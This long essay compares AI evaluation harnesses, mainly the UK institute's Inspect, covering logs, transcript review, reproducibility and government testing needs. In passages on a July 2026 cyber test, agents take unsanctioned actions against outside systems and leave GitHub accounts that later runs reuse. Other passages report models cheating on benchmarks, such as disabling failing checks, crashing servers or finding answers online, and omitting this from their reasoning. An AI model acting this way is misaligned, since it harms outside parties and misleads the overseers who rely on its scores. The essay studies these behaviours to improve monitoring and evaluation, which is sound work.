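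These actions occurred in about 8% of the runs, but that figure isn't an estimate of how often agents behave this way in general. All the runs came from one evaluation, and the model developers' filters against cyber misuse were off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the task within the rules. But AISI notes that agents sometimes acted this way even with correct instructions.

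Better host isolation would have made no difference, because a virtual machine separates the model's commands from the tester's other systems but doesn't determine which outside systems those commands may contact. As METR's guide puts it, "Isolation bounds where the agent can go, not what it does." If the network is open, the agent can contact almost any outside system, and reading the transcript the next day is too late to prevent it.

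AISI has announced several changes:

- It is adding finer network controls to its cyber exercises. It already used them in all its other evaluations.
- Staff will have to justify internet access for each test, where it had been the default for this kind of work.
- New monitoring will watch evaluations as they run, and will be able to flag or block actions outside the task.
- Test designers will assume that a capable model may exceed its instructions, and will limit the possible effects in advance.
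- Additional checks will confirm that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it in the intended way.

AISI is also checking older tests for similar behaviour. It had scanned about 40,000 past transcripts by the time iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and it plans an independent review with METR.

These changes don't alter Inspect's basic boundary. Testers can already restrict network access through the sandbox's configuration, and approval policies can stop a command before it runs. The October changelog also includes work on "sentinels", monitors that can follow an agent's steps during a run, but doesn't link them to the incident.

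Choosing network controls will be harder. A short list of permitted download sites would probably have given the agents most of the tools they needed, but it would also have made the test less realistic, because a real attacker can use the whole internet. AISI says it wants to preserve that realism. For the most capable models, a simulated internet inside the sandbox may be the better compromise, though it would take much more work to build and would never be complete.

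## Logs, the log viewer and repeating a run

After stopping the runs in July 2026, UK AISI's staff reviewed all 122 of them, using automated scans of the transcripts and their own reading. UK AISI attributes 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the other two to a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent had left accounts and other material on GitHub, with instructions for reusing them, and later agents found and used them. The runs were therefore not independent, which reviewers could not have learned from a table of scores.

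A review like this depends on what the harness saved. Inspect writes a log for every task it runs, even if the run fails.

### What a log contains

UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* reference lists more than a hundred fields. The main ones cover:

| Part of the log | Contents |
|---|---|
| Status | Whether the run succeeded, failed or was cancelled |
| Task | Name, version, parameters, source file and dataset |
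| Model | Name, address and settings, and any models in other roles |
| Software | Package versions and the git commit of the test's code |
| Configuration | Limits, number of epochs and approval policy |
| Results | Metrics for each scorer, with counts of scored and unscored samples |
| Usage | Tokens for each model and role, and start and finish times |
| Samples | Input, target, conversation, answer, scores, errors and transcript |

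The transcript lists a sample's events in order, including each model call with the input Inspect sent. That input can differ from the final conversation. For example, if an agent's history grew too long and Inspect replaced part of it with a summary, the transcript shows which version the model received at each step.

The log also records changes made during a run. If an operator raises the time limit halfway through, the log keeps the old value, the new one, and who made the change. It also records whether the folder containing the test's code had uncommitted changes, but not what those changes were. A run with uncommitted changes can't be rebuilt from the commit alone. Committing the code before any important run avoids this problem.

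By default, Inspect saves the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. This is usually enough to check that a setting reached the provider. A tester who suspects a fault that appears late in long conversations needs `--log-model-api`, which saves every call.

### How Inspect stores and edits logs

Logs can reach several gigabytes. According to UK AISI's *Log Files* guide, the default `.eval` format typically takes an eighth of the space of the older JSON format. It also lets a program read only the header, a short summary of every sample, or one complete sample.

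Agent logs used to grow much faster than the conversations in them, because the log stored the whole conversation so far with every model call. If each turn adds one block of text, a run of 100 turns stores 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 blocks, though only 100 are different. Since version 0.3.206, Inspect has stored each repeated message only once. Together with better compression, this made the logs of typical agent benchmarks about ten times smaller.

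A tester who finds a grading mistake can correct a score in the log. Inspect keeps the original value and records the author and reason for the change. This is a good audit trail for honest corrections but doesn't protect against tampering, because anyone who can write to the file can also edit it directly.

In October 2026, the UK AI Security Institute fixed two faults in Inspect that affected how far testers could trust a log. In the first, an agent's edit to an earlier message could also change the logged input of a past model call, so the transcript might show a prompt that the model never received. The institute fixed this on 25 October. In the second, Inspect imported Python files named in a log when a user edited the log or recomputed its metrics, which could have run untrusted code if the log came from a stranger. The institute stopped these imports on 28 October.

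### From the results table to a single tool call

The command `inspect view` opens the logs in a web browser. Suppose an agent has failed 12 of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, and the tester wants to know why:

1. The results table has one row per sample, with the target, the answer and the score. The tester filters it to show only incorrect answers.
2. In one row the answer is blank. Either the model gave no answer or the scorer failed to find it, so the tester opens the sample.
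3. The scoring tab shows the target, the answer and the scorer's explanation. The model never submitted a flag.
4. The messages tab shows every tool call and its result. In one call the model printed a large file, and Inspect cut off the output before the line that contained the flag.

The tester now has to decide what the failure means. A better agent might have searched the file instead of printing all of it, so the score may still partly reflect the agent's ability. But if the same thing happened in eight of the 12 failures, the output limit would explain more of the result than the model's hacking skill.

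With repeated runs, the tester can sort the table to group all attempts at the same question. In an example from UK AISI's *Log Viewer* guide, a model failed one of its attempts at a question because it wrote a function call incorrectly, a cause that an average over the attempts would not show.

The viewer also shows samples while they are still running, so a tester can notice a broken container in the first few minutes and stop the run rather than let it fail all night. Inspect can copy new events to a shared folder at regular intervals, so colleagues can follow the run from other machines.

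To publish results, the tester runs `inspect view bundle`, which puts the viewer and a set of logs in one folder for an ordinary web server. Readers can then open individual samples without installing Inspect. The folder includes a file meant to keep search engines from indexing it, but crawlers can ignore it. Published logs usually contain the questions and targets, so both could end up in a future model's training data or a future agent's web search results.

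### Tables and automated scans

Reading every sample soon becomes impractical. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* (Wynne and Ududec, 2025) describes a set of Inspect runs in which nine models each attempted 71 hacking tasks ten times, producing 6,390 transcripts. Many were longer than 10,000 words, and 1,000 transcripts of that length contain more than ten million words.

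For questions that need only numbers, Inspect can turn a folder of logs into tables with one row per run, sample, message or event. A tester could use the sample table to check whether failed runs were more likely to have reached the token limit. UK AISI's *Log Dataframes* guide recommends the default summary columns for large collections of logs, because Inspect can read them without loading full transcripts.

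AISI and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout to answer questions about behaviour that require reading transcripts. Its basic unit is a *scanner*, a function that examines a transcript and returns a result, such as whether the model refused the task. Some scanners search for a text pattern, while others use a language model. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout* page, users can check a scanner against examples labelled by people. Scout also reads transcripts from sources other than Inspect, including Claude Code.

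METR runs Scout on finished evaluations. The example in METR's *Running Scout Scans* guide uses separate scanners for reward hacking (getting a high score by an unintended route), deliberate underperformance and broken environments. A scanner can also serve as a scorer, so the log can show both whether the model solved the task and whether it cheated on each sample.

### What the older harnesses save

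EleutherAI's harness saves overall results, task versions and settings in one file. It saves individual replies to a second file only if the user adds `--log_samples`. Each line of the second file has the question, the exact request, the raw reply, the extracted answer and the score. It also has hashes, short codes computed from the text, which let a researcher quickly check whether two runs used the same prompts. This format works well for tests with one request per question, but is poorly suited to recording a long series of tool calls.

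HELM went furthest in publishing its records. Liang and colleagues released the prompts and replies from all their runs, and visitors to the results website can go from a score in a table to the questions behind it. Anyone who doubted a score could investigate it without paying to repeat the run.

Among the earlier harnesses, OpenAI Evals produces the logs most similar to Inspect's transcripts. It writes a line for each event, such as a call to the model or a comparison with the right answer, and labels it with the sample's identifier. Custom code can add its own events. By default, the log is saved in a temporary folder, which the operating system may empty, so a user who wants to keep it has to choose another location.

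Inspect's advantage for evaluating agents is that it records complete transcripts by default and has a viewer designed for them. A researcher running multiple-choice tests on a base model would gain much less from these features.

### When the score misled

In November 2025, Hamin and Edelman of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, published the results of a search for cheating in CAISI's old test records. They define cheating as invalidating a measurement by exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how it works in practice.

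The search tool was built with Inspect. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains that three language models read each transcript along with a list of known forms of cheating and information about the intended solution. Each rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and the tool reported cases with an average rating of at least 5. People then checked every reported case of successful cheating.

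| Benchmark | What the agents did | Share of runs solved this way |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Found flags or solutions online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Got past the tests without a real fix | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

These are minimum figures, because the reviewers may have missed some cases. Averages over all models also hide differences between them. On SWE-bench Verified, CAISI found five tasks that OpenAI's o4-mini had passed by getting around the tests, and none for the other four models. Those five are 1% of o4-mini's 498 tasks, enough to affect a close comparison.

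One CVE-Bench task required a specially formatted request that would send a server into an infinite loop. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer counted this as a success. In a SWE-bench task, o4-mini had to fix the cause of a failing check in some software, but it disabled the check instead, and the tests passed.

Cheating this rare would barely change most Cybench and SWE-bench scores. The 4.8% on CVE-Bench is more worrying, because it would be almost a quarter of the successes if models had solved, say, 20% of the tasks.

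More recent models try to cheat more often than these figures might suggest. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports attempts to cheat in hacking tests, successful or not, by every model tested. The rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. When AISI asked the models about their cheating, they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so a monitor has to read their actions as well.

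METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on this. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes half the time. From the transcripts, METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent. Depending on how METR treated the cheating attempts, the time horizon was either 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. METR didn't consider either figure reliable.

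### Scores that were too low

Transcripts can also show that a model did better than its score suggests. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied runs of 13 models on 50 tasks from τ-Bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and must follow a written policy. The paper measured the chance of solving a task five times out of five, a version of Inspect's `pass_k`.

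The team first looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, especially those where stronger models did worse. They used these to write a rubric for two model judges, which read the transcripts alongside the expected answers. They then checked each task by hand and found faults in 25 of the 50. In nine, the expected answer conflicted with the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or the grading. Without the faulty tasks, the average score rose from 20.8% to 40.0%.

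The faulty tasks were half the benchmark, so their average must have been 2 × 20.8 − 40.0 = 1.6%. Removing any 25 tasks that agents almost never solve would have roughly doubled the score, so the result depends on whether those tasks were faulty or just hard. A team at Amazon had separately flagged 24 tasks, 20 of which were among the 25. Removing only those 20 gives an average between 33% and 35%. The benchmark clearly underestimated the agents, though perhaps by slightly less than the 40.0% average suggests.

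The transcripts also showed a weakness in GPT-4 Turbo that its score did not reflect. On 13 of the valid tasks, the simulated airline customer pressed the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, although the two models had similar scores.

Several of the paper's authors, including Allaire, work for organisations that make tools for reading logs, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their evidence is still fairly easy to check, because they published the rubrics, the transcripts and a verdict on every task. The case study used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's software and Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce, so it supports reading transcripts in general and not Inspect in particular. (Transluce's Docent can also import Inspect logs.)

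### Objections to reading transcripts

CVE-Bench was supposed to test whether a model could exploit a particular flaw, and flooding a server with data is very little evidence of that. The objection that any success should count does have some force here, since a real attacker who wanted a server offline wouldn't care which method worked.

Evaluators should fix their benchmarks, as others argue, but that doesn't replace reading transcripts. CAISI now runs coding tests offline and limits internet access in hacking tests to software packages and approved sites. It learned which gaps to close by reading transcripts, and a more capable model may find new ones.

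The most serious objection is that a model judge can be wrong too. In the airline study, GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks as faulty, including 23 of the 25 that the team considered faulty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25. The other 12 and nine flags were false alarms, so removing every task that either judge flagged would have discarded a lot of valid data. Judges this accurate are useful for choosing what a person should read, but much less suitable for changing scores automatically.

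Judging a finished conversation can cost much less than producing it. The agent in the earlier token-limit example processes almost 500,000 tokens, but its finished conversation is 31,000 tokens long, so three model judges could each read it once for less than a fifth of the tokens the agent used. Human checking will often cost more than the judges.

### Running the same test again

Inspect can turn a log back into a configuration file and use that file to start a new run:

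```
inspect log export-config logs/sweater.eval > sweater.yaml
inspect eval --run-config sweater.yaml
```

The file doesn't contain the test's code or Inspect itself, so the tester must first restore the recorded commit and package versions. Until 6 October 2026, Inspect also rejected exported files that specified which tokens counted towards the limit.

A repeated run can also give a different score by chance. If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 200 questions correctly, a gap of nearly 10 points between two runs would be unremarkable. The typical gap is smaller if the model always gets some questions right and others wrong. The tester can better estimate it from the spread between epochs in the original log.

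The harder problem is that the model may no longer be the same. DeepSeek, for example, replaced the model behind `deepseek-v4-flash`, and a log from before the change can't restore the old one. Inspect now records the provider's identifiers for requests and replies, which may help a company trace what happened. Testers can keep a model fixed only if they hold its weights, and even then small numerical differences between machines can change some replies.

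The harness changes as well. The UK AI Security Institute published eleven releases between 6 and 31 October, and in the 9 October release it warned that some multimodal baselines might shift. Suppose a test puts the question "What does this chart show?" before the image. If a solver such as `chain_of_thought()` rewrote the question, older versions moved it after the image, while the new version keeps the original order. This is an improvement, but a model tested in September and another tested in November would have received different prompts from the same test.

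Other fixes that month could also change scores, although their changelog entries had no such warning. For example, the `exact()` scorer had given full marks whenever cleaning up a target left nothing to compare. Such cases are probably rare, but a tester can't tell from the version number alone whether a benchmark contains any.

Staying on one version avoids these shifts but means missing the security fixes described earlier. A sensible compromise is to keep one version for a whole comparison, then upgrade and run at least one unchanged model under both versions. Comparing that model's results question by question would show how much the upgrade affects that test.

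### Version numbers and fixed specifications

EleutherAI's harness reports the task's version number next to its score, which is easier for readers to check than a list of packages. The version number helps only if the maintainers notice that a change matters and increase the number. A change to code shared by many tasks, like Inspect's change to multimodal prompts, could leave every task's version number the same. Inspect logs also have a field for the task version, which has the same weakness.

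HELM's saved RunSpec fixes more of the settings, and the saved requests remove any doubt about how a particular version of HELM interpreted them.

Neither approach covers everything outside the harness. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and a task version would have been the same in both cases. CAISI learned of the difference from transcripts the others had published, according to its *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, because the benchmark's documentation didn't clearly state which setup was right.

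Published records also remain useful after a model is withdrawn. OpenAI shut down the original davinci in January 2024, so nobody can repeat HELM's test of it, but researchers can still read the prompts, apply a new scorer to the replies and check whether the old conclusion holds.

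## What government testing required, and which design choices met it

Confidentiality and limited time place different demands on a harness than a public leaderboard does. HELM's team could publish all its prompts and replies, partly because it used public tests, but much of AISI's work has to stay private. In the joint test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), for example, UK AISI published no results on biology. (US AISI became CAISI in 2025.) The two institutes also had only a limited period to test the model before its release.

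### What AISI's tests have to do

In October 2024, the UK AI Security Institute described three tiers of testing, which it was still piloting:

| Tier | Methods | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Automated tests in many areas | A few days |
| 2 | Elicitation by hand, new attacks on safeguards, some expert testing | 1–2 weeks |
| 3 | Full expert testing, sometimes with studies of people using the model | Several weeks |

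With quality checks and reporting, the first tier takes one or two weeks. A worrying or surprising result leads AISI to start the next tier. AISI treats it as an open question how well one tier predicts the next. If the first tier misses a problem, AISI might never run the slower tests that would have found it, so even the quick tests need a reasonable attempt at elicitation.

AISI's accounts of its testing imply seven requirements. It tests models from several companies, some of them unreleased, and needs automated results within days. It asks open-ended questions written by experts and sets tasks for agents. It tries to draw out nearly as much from a model as a determined user could, and compares the results with those of people or earlier models. It reports its findings to the developer before release and to government, and both have reason to check them.

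Inspect's design is especially well suited to how AISI prepares evaluations. Before a model arrives, AISI sets the questions, the scoring rules and the form of the final report. It can't choose the final prompts and tool settings until it has seen how the model behaves, so it leaves them open. In Inspect's terms, AISI fixes the dataset and scorer in advance and can change the solver later.

### The four designs against the requirements

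This is how the four harnesses compare:

| Requirement | Inspect | EleutherAI's harness | HELM | OpenAI Evals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several companies' models, some unreleased | Strong | Strong for local weights | Good for plain text | Built around OpenAI's format |
| Automated results in days | Yes, including agents | Yes, for short questions | Yes, for short questions | Yes, for short questions |
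| Open-ended questions | Built-in graders | Grader needs custom code | Needs added metrics | Built-in graders |
| Agent tasks | Built in, with sandboxes | Poor fit | Poor fit | Possible, without a general sandbox |
| Elicitation | Strong | Mainly prompt formats | Limited by design | Good |
| Comparison with earlier models | Good if the tester reruns them | Strong on public benchmarks | Strong, but no longer growing | Weak |
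| Findings others can check | Full transcripts | Replies, if the user saves them | Published prompts and replies | Event logs |

The harnesses overlap on the first row, since HELM also has separate code for each company and handles plain questions well. Inspect is better with tools, reasoning text and private models, but even there its common interface leaves testers with plenty of work. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 before release, the early version had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. After a first full run, they used a separate set of development tasks to fix more faults, then ran everything again.

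In that test, UK AISI's software and reasoning evaluations took about 11,300 attempts per model, 10,000 of them on variants of one task about faulty tools. A harness that ran these one at a time, or lost the finished ones after a crash, could easily miss a deadline. But running the attempts is only part of the work. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, although about 1,000 agent runs should in theory take a day, because staff also have to debug new interfaces, choose a scaffold, repair broken tasks and check suspicious successes. Inspect's retries and reuse of finished samples save time on interrupted runs but do little to speed up this other work.

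For open-ended questions, OpenAI Evals was already a reasonable choice, since it had model-graded templates and a procedure for comparing the graders' scores with human judgments. AISI would have had to calibrate its graders against experts whichever harness it used.

The widest gap is in agent tasks. AISI relies heavily on capture-the-flag exercises, and only Inspect comes with everything they need.

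AISI lists five ways to elicit more from a model: better prompts, different settings, further training, bypassing safeguards, and scaffolding. Inspect lets testers change the prompts, settings and scaffold without changing the questions, and add jailbreaks from a package. With any harness, testers need the developer's cooperation to train a model further or to get a version without safeguards. HELM uses standard prompts and a temperature of 0, which leaves little room for elicitation. For the software tests of o1, UK AISI compared temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1 and chose 1 because it worked best overall.

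HELM usefully assigns every question to a training, validation or test split, whereas Inspect leaves this separation to the tester. AISI keeps its tuning tasks apart from its test tasks because an agent tuned on the test itself would score too high.

Elicitation also makes it harder to compare models. In the Claude test, the institutes had tuned their agents particularly for Claude. This is a cautious way to test whether a new model is much more dangerous than those already available, because if a Claude model with a well-tuned agent barely beats GPT-4o with a poorly suited one, the new model probably adds little danger. But the tuning also makes small differences between models hard to interpret, as the institutes acknowledged.

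Changes to a test can also make its scores hard to compare. Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* describes version labels such as 3-A. A new number means that scores may no longer be comparable, while a new letter marks only a change in how users call the test. When the number changes, the tester can rerun older models, but this is expensive for agents and impossible for models that no longer exist. EleutherAI's harness has the advantage on public benchmarks because so many published scores come from it.

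On the last row, HELM's published records are the most open, and Inspect's transcripts are the most useful for agents. During the o1 test, specialists from two US security agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency, reviewed transcripts of the hacking tasks. They commented on the tasks' realism and the model's strengths, which they couldn't have done from final answers alone. However, UK AISI didn't inspect every software run by hand, and warned that formatting errors might have caused some good solutions to fail.

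### What a harness can't supply

The Engineering Playbook, which the UK AI Security Institute released in June 2026, makes the harness one of five layers:

- *Evaluate* is the framework for writing and running tests.
- *Isolate* covers sandboxes and how to match them to the risk.
- *Connect* sits between researchers and model providers, so that an organisation can audit calls and control costs.
- *Run* is the platform researchers work on, including their machines, data and computing power.
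- *Scale* provides supercomputers for the largest open-weight models.

A government that installs only Inspect gets the first layer and part of the second. AISI's record therefore doesn't reflect Inspect alone, because some of AISI's achievements and failures come from the other layers. For instance, either the harness or the network around the sandboxes could have provided the monitoring that AISI lacked during the July 2026 incident.

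AISI also needs things that no software provides: time to test before release, technical discussions with the developer, and access to a version of the model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. If a model refuses to hack, its hacking score is weak evidence of what it could do without its safeguards, however good the agent is.

### Extending an older harness

AISI could have added agent support to an existing harness. Husain's notes on Allaire's talk list reproducibility at scale and support for custom tests as the motives for Inspect. The notes don't discuss extending an older harness, so that option has to be judged on its merits.

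The best reason to extend an existing harness was its library of tests. EleutherAI's harness and HELM came with large collections of benchmarks that researchers had already used and corrected, while AISI had to assemble its own. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* presented dozens of tests six months after Inspect's release, developed over several months with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute. Reimplementing a benchmark can also introduce discrepancies like the one that lowered LLaMA-65B's MMLU score by about 15 points. Scores from an established harness would have been easier to compare with published ones.

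The main reason not to extend EleutherAI's harness or HELM was that both assume one request and one response. To run agents, AISI would have had to rebuild almost everything between loading a question and scoring the answer. It could have kept the code that loads datasets and compares text, but that part is easier to write. The maintainers would also have had to accept and maintain a lot of code that few of their existing users needed. If they refused, AISI would have had its own version, and merging later improvements from the original would have become harder over time.

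OpenAI Evals was the strongest candidate. It had solvers, model graders and event logs, and Inspect borrowed the idea of solvers from it. It also included a version of MLAgentBench, a benchmark in which agents try to improve machine-learning programs. When US AISI tested o1, it took inspiration from that version's scoring, which measures an agent against human results, but wrote its own scoring code and ran the tasks in Inspect.

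OpenAI decides what goes into this project, and AISI tests OpenAI's models, so AISI had a particular reason not to depend on it. The licence allows a separate copy, which would have given AISI control, but AISI would have had to maintain that copy alone. AISI would have faced the same burden if it had relied on either existing project, since HELM went into maintenance mode in 2026 and OpenAI's repository now has little activity. The original decision has therefore turned out well, for reasons AISI couldn't have known in early 2024.

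The gap between Inspect and OpenAI Evals was also much smaller at first, because Inspect's earliest versions had no sandboxes and no general-purpose agent. AISI was betting that it would soon need both and could add them more quickly to a new design than to an old one. Inspect had both within about four months of its public announcement, which supports the bet but doesn't prove that extending OpenAI Evals would have been slower.

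A third option was to keep an older harness for questions and build a new one only for agents. Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, divided its general capability tests this way. It used OpenCompass, another open-source harness, as its main platform for coding, reasoning, mathematics, instruction-following and knowledge, and reused results from OpenCompass's leaderboard where they were available. For two agent benchmarks, GAIA and USACO, it used Inspect's ReAct agent with a limit of 75 messages and a separate Docker container for each sample.

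Using two harnesses means maintaining two sets of connections to each model and two kinds of log. This is tolerable for public models but less attractive for an institute that gets a few weeks with an unreleased model whose interface may have faults, because staff would have to find and fix each fault twice. A new harness was probably the right choice for AISI's agent tests. The argument is weaker for public question-and-answer benchmarks, where AISI rebuilt tests that already worked elsewhere for the convenience of having one system.

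### Where the older tools are still better

Government testers mostly evaluate finished assistants, but people training a model need to know whether each new version is better than the last, even before the model can follow instructions. EleutherAI's harness is better for this because log-probabilities can show progress before the model gives usable answers.

The same harness is the natural choice for reproducing a published log-probability score. A tester could write an Inspect scorer to do this, but would then have to explain any difference in spacing, length correction or prompt format.

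HELM is still the best example of a fixed comparison across many kinds of measurement. It is in maintenance mode, though, so a team starting now might do better to copy its grid of metrics into an actively maintained harness. OpenAI Evals is harder to recommend for new work, unless the team already has tests in it and doesn't need sandboxes.

### What the adopters' evidence is worth

Apollo Research had run tens of thousands of samples on its own framework before its three-month trial of Inspect in 2024. It wanted to stop duplicating other people's work and to share tests more easily, because moving its tests into partners' frameworks had been painful. But it worried that it would lose control (the concern behind its type-safety objection), that a general tool would be more complicated than it needed, that new features would come more slowly, and that migration would take weeks and introduce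 bugs.

During the trial, Apollo built and ran tests at scale and met various problems, none of which it considered fundamental. Allaire's team impressed Apollo by often answering complex questions within minutes or hours and adding many features by the next morning. This is good evidence about the team in 2024 but weaker evidence about the architecture, and a project with many more users may not be able to keep up such service. Apollo also called Inspect a "Schelling point", an option people choose because they expect others to choose it. That is a sensible reason to adopt Inspect, but it would apply to any framework that enough people had already picked.

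The Playbook announcement slightly overstates Apollo's testimony. It lists secure sandboxes and interpretability tools (for studying what happens inside a model) as features Apollo cited, but Apollo's post gives them as examples of what it expected Inspect to add. Inspect already had Docker sandboxes by then, so Apollo presumably meant stronger ones.

METR's move to Inspect is harder to explain by a lack of features, because its own platform, Vivaria, already started task environments, ran agents in them, displayed their requests and actions, and let staff comment on individual steps. METR's *Vivaria* site now recommends Inspect for new projects and says that METR is reducing work on new Vivaria features, but gives no reasons. In the Playbook announcement, METR's Mischa Spiegelmock calls Inspect "absolutely central" to its evaluations and says METR has built its own cloud platform on top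 of it. Replacing working software is expensive, so the move is stronger evidence in favor of Inspect's design than praise would be. Still, METR might have moved just to share the cost of maintenance, even if it thought the two designs equally good.

These users are not fully independent of AISI. UK AISI says it helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandboxes, and METR and Apollo both planned or made contributions to Inspect. Organisations that tried Inspect and rejected it also have less reason to write about it. Shanghai AI Lab is less closely tied to AISI, but its choice shows only that Inspect is useful for testing agents, even to a team that prefers another tool for question-answering tests.

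### Inspect in government reports

Most of the British evidence describes Inspect's use only in general terms. In 2025, Allaire said that AISI used Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations. In its 2026 announcement, AISI said that Inspect powers "many" of its frontier evaluations, though the change of wording may mean nothing. UK AISI's account of its software tests of o1 describes the agent's tools and virtual machine in some detail but doesn't name the harness, so it doesn't show which parts of Inspect the testers used.

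American reports are often more specific. For the o1 test, US AISI moved the hacking benchmark Cybench and MLAgentBench to Inspect. CAISI, its successor, named no harness in its December 2025 evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking and referred readers to an earlier report for its methods, but two evaluations from 2026 give more detail.

In May, CAISI published results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, using Inspect's built-in ReAct agent for the agent tests. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and controlled the scaffold and token budget to make models comparable. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the leading ones, while by DeepSeek's own figures the gap was about two months. CAISI attributes much of the difference between these estimates to the choice of benchmarks, some of which were private. Any competent harness could have run those benchmarks, so the finding supports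 independent testing more than it supports Inspect.

CAISI estimates this lag with a statistical model from educational testing. It gives each AI model a capability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and sets the chance of success at

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \delta)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time, and one that is one unit higher succeeds 73% of the time. The method lets CAISI compare models that haven't all taken the same tests, but it assumes that each task's difficulty stays the same. If an upgrade to the harness made an agent better at using its tools, newer models would appear more capable than they are, unless CAISI reran some older models.

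CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) used the same agent and describes more of the work involved. ExploitBench tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. CAISI rebuilt it in Inspect and adjusted the ReAct agent to match the official version closely. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers and reached the American ones through cloud services. For the capability tests, it used versions of the American models with their outer safeguards turned off.

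The report also gives the formula for the token budget. Output tokens count in full, each new input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, adds another 0.02. In the earlier example, an agent whose conversation grew by 1,000 tokens a turn used up a plain limit of 500,000 tokens after 31 turns. Under CAISI's formula, which gives much less weight to rereading the conversation history, the same agent could run for about 190 turns if the model wrote half of the new text.

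A comparison can be unfair even when every model uses the same agent and budget. CAISI says its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffold and budget. If these differences lowered every model's score equally, the ranking would not change. But in the AgentCanary safety study, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score changed more between agent frameworks than any other model's. It would be worthwhile to check the eight-month figure with a second scaffold, especially for the software and hacking tests.

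CAISI did check part of its set-up by reproducing the developers' own scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for both Chinese models, and on a mathematics test for GLM-5.2. This makes a serious fault in how it ran the models less likely. Neither benchmark tests agents, though, so a fault in the tools or the agent loop could have gone unnoticed.

### Testing the harness itself

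Most of the evidence for Inspect is testimony from its builder and from organisations that adopted it. Controlled evidence would be more useful, but the closest studies address other questions. Hugging Face's 2023 comparison ran the same models and benchmark through three implementations, none of them Inspect, and involved no agents. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard varied models and scaffolds within its own software. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) mentions research on how different scaffolds affect its time horizons, which also concerns the agent rather than the evaluation framework.

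People often confuse the evaluation framework with the agent scaffold it runs. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's measurements, objects that METR tested models in a "proprietary harness called 'Inspect'" that was almost certainly worse than Claude Code or Codex. Inspect is neither proprietary nor METR's, and it can run both of those agents. The objection is reasonable in that METR's results might have understated what the models could do because of the scaffold it chose. METR now lists Claude Code and Codex among the scaffolds it may choose.

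A proper comparison would run the same agent loop, with the same prompts, tools, limits and models, in Inspect and in another harness. Vivaria would be a good choice for the other harness because it still works and METR designed it for agents. If everything else were the same, the scores should agree to within chance, and a larger gap would suggest a fault in one of the two harnesses. ExploitBench would allow a version of this test that takes less work, because an official implementation and CAISI's Inspect version both exist.

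Because equal scores wouldn't show which harness is better for a government, the study should also measure how many hours it takes to connect an unfamiliar model, how many runs fail for reasons unrelated to the model, and how long a second team needs to reproduce the result. The organisers could also plant a few faults, such as a broken tool or a wrong answer key, and count how many of them reviewers find in each harness's logs. The teams should be equally experienced with the harness they use, because otherwise the results would mostly reflect differences in experience.
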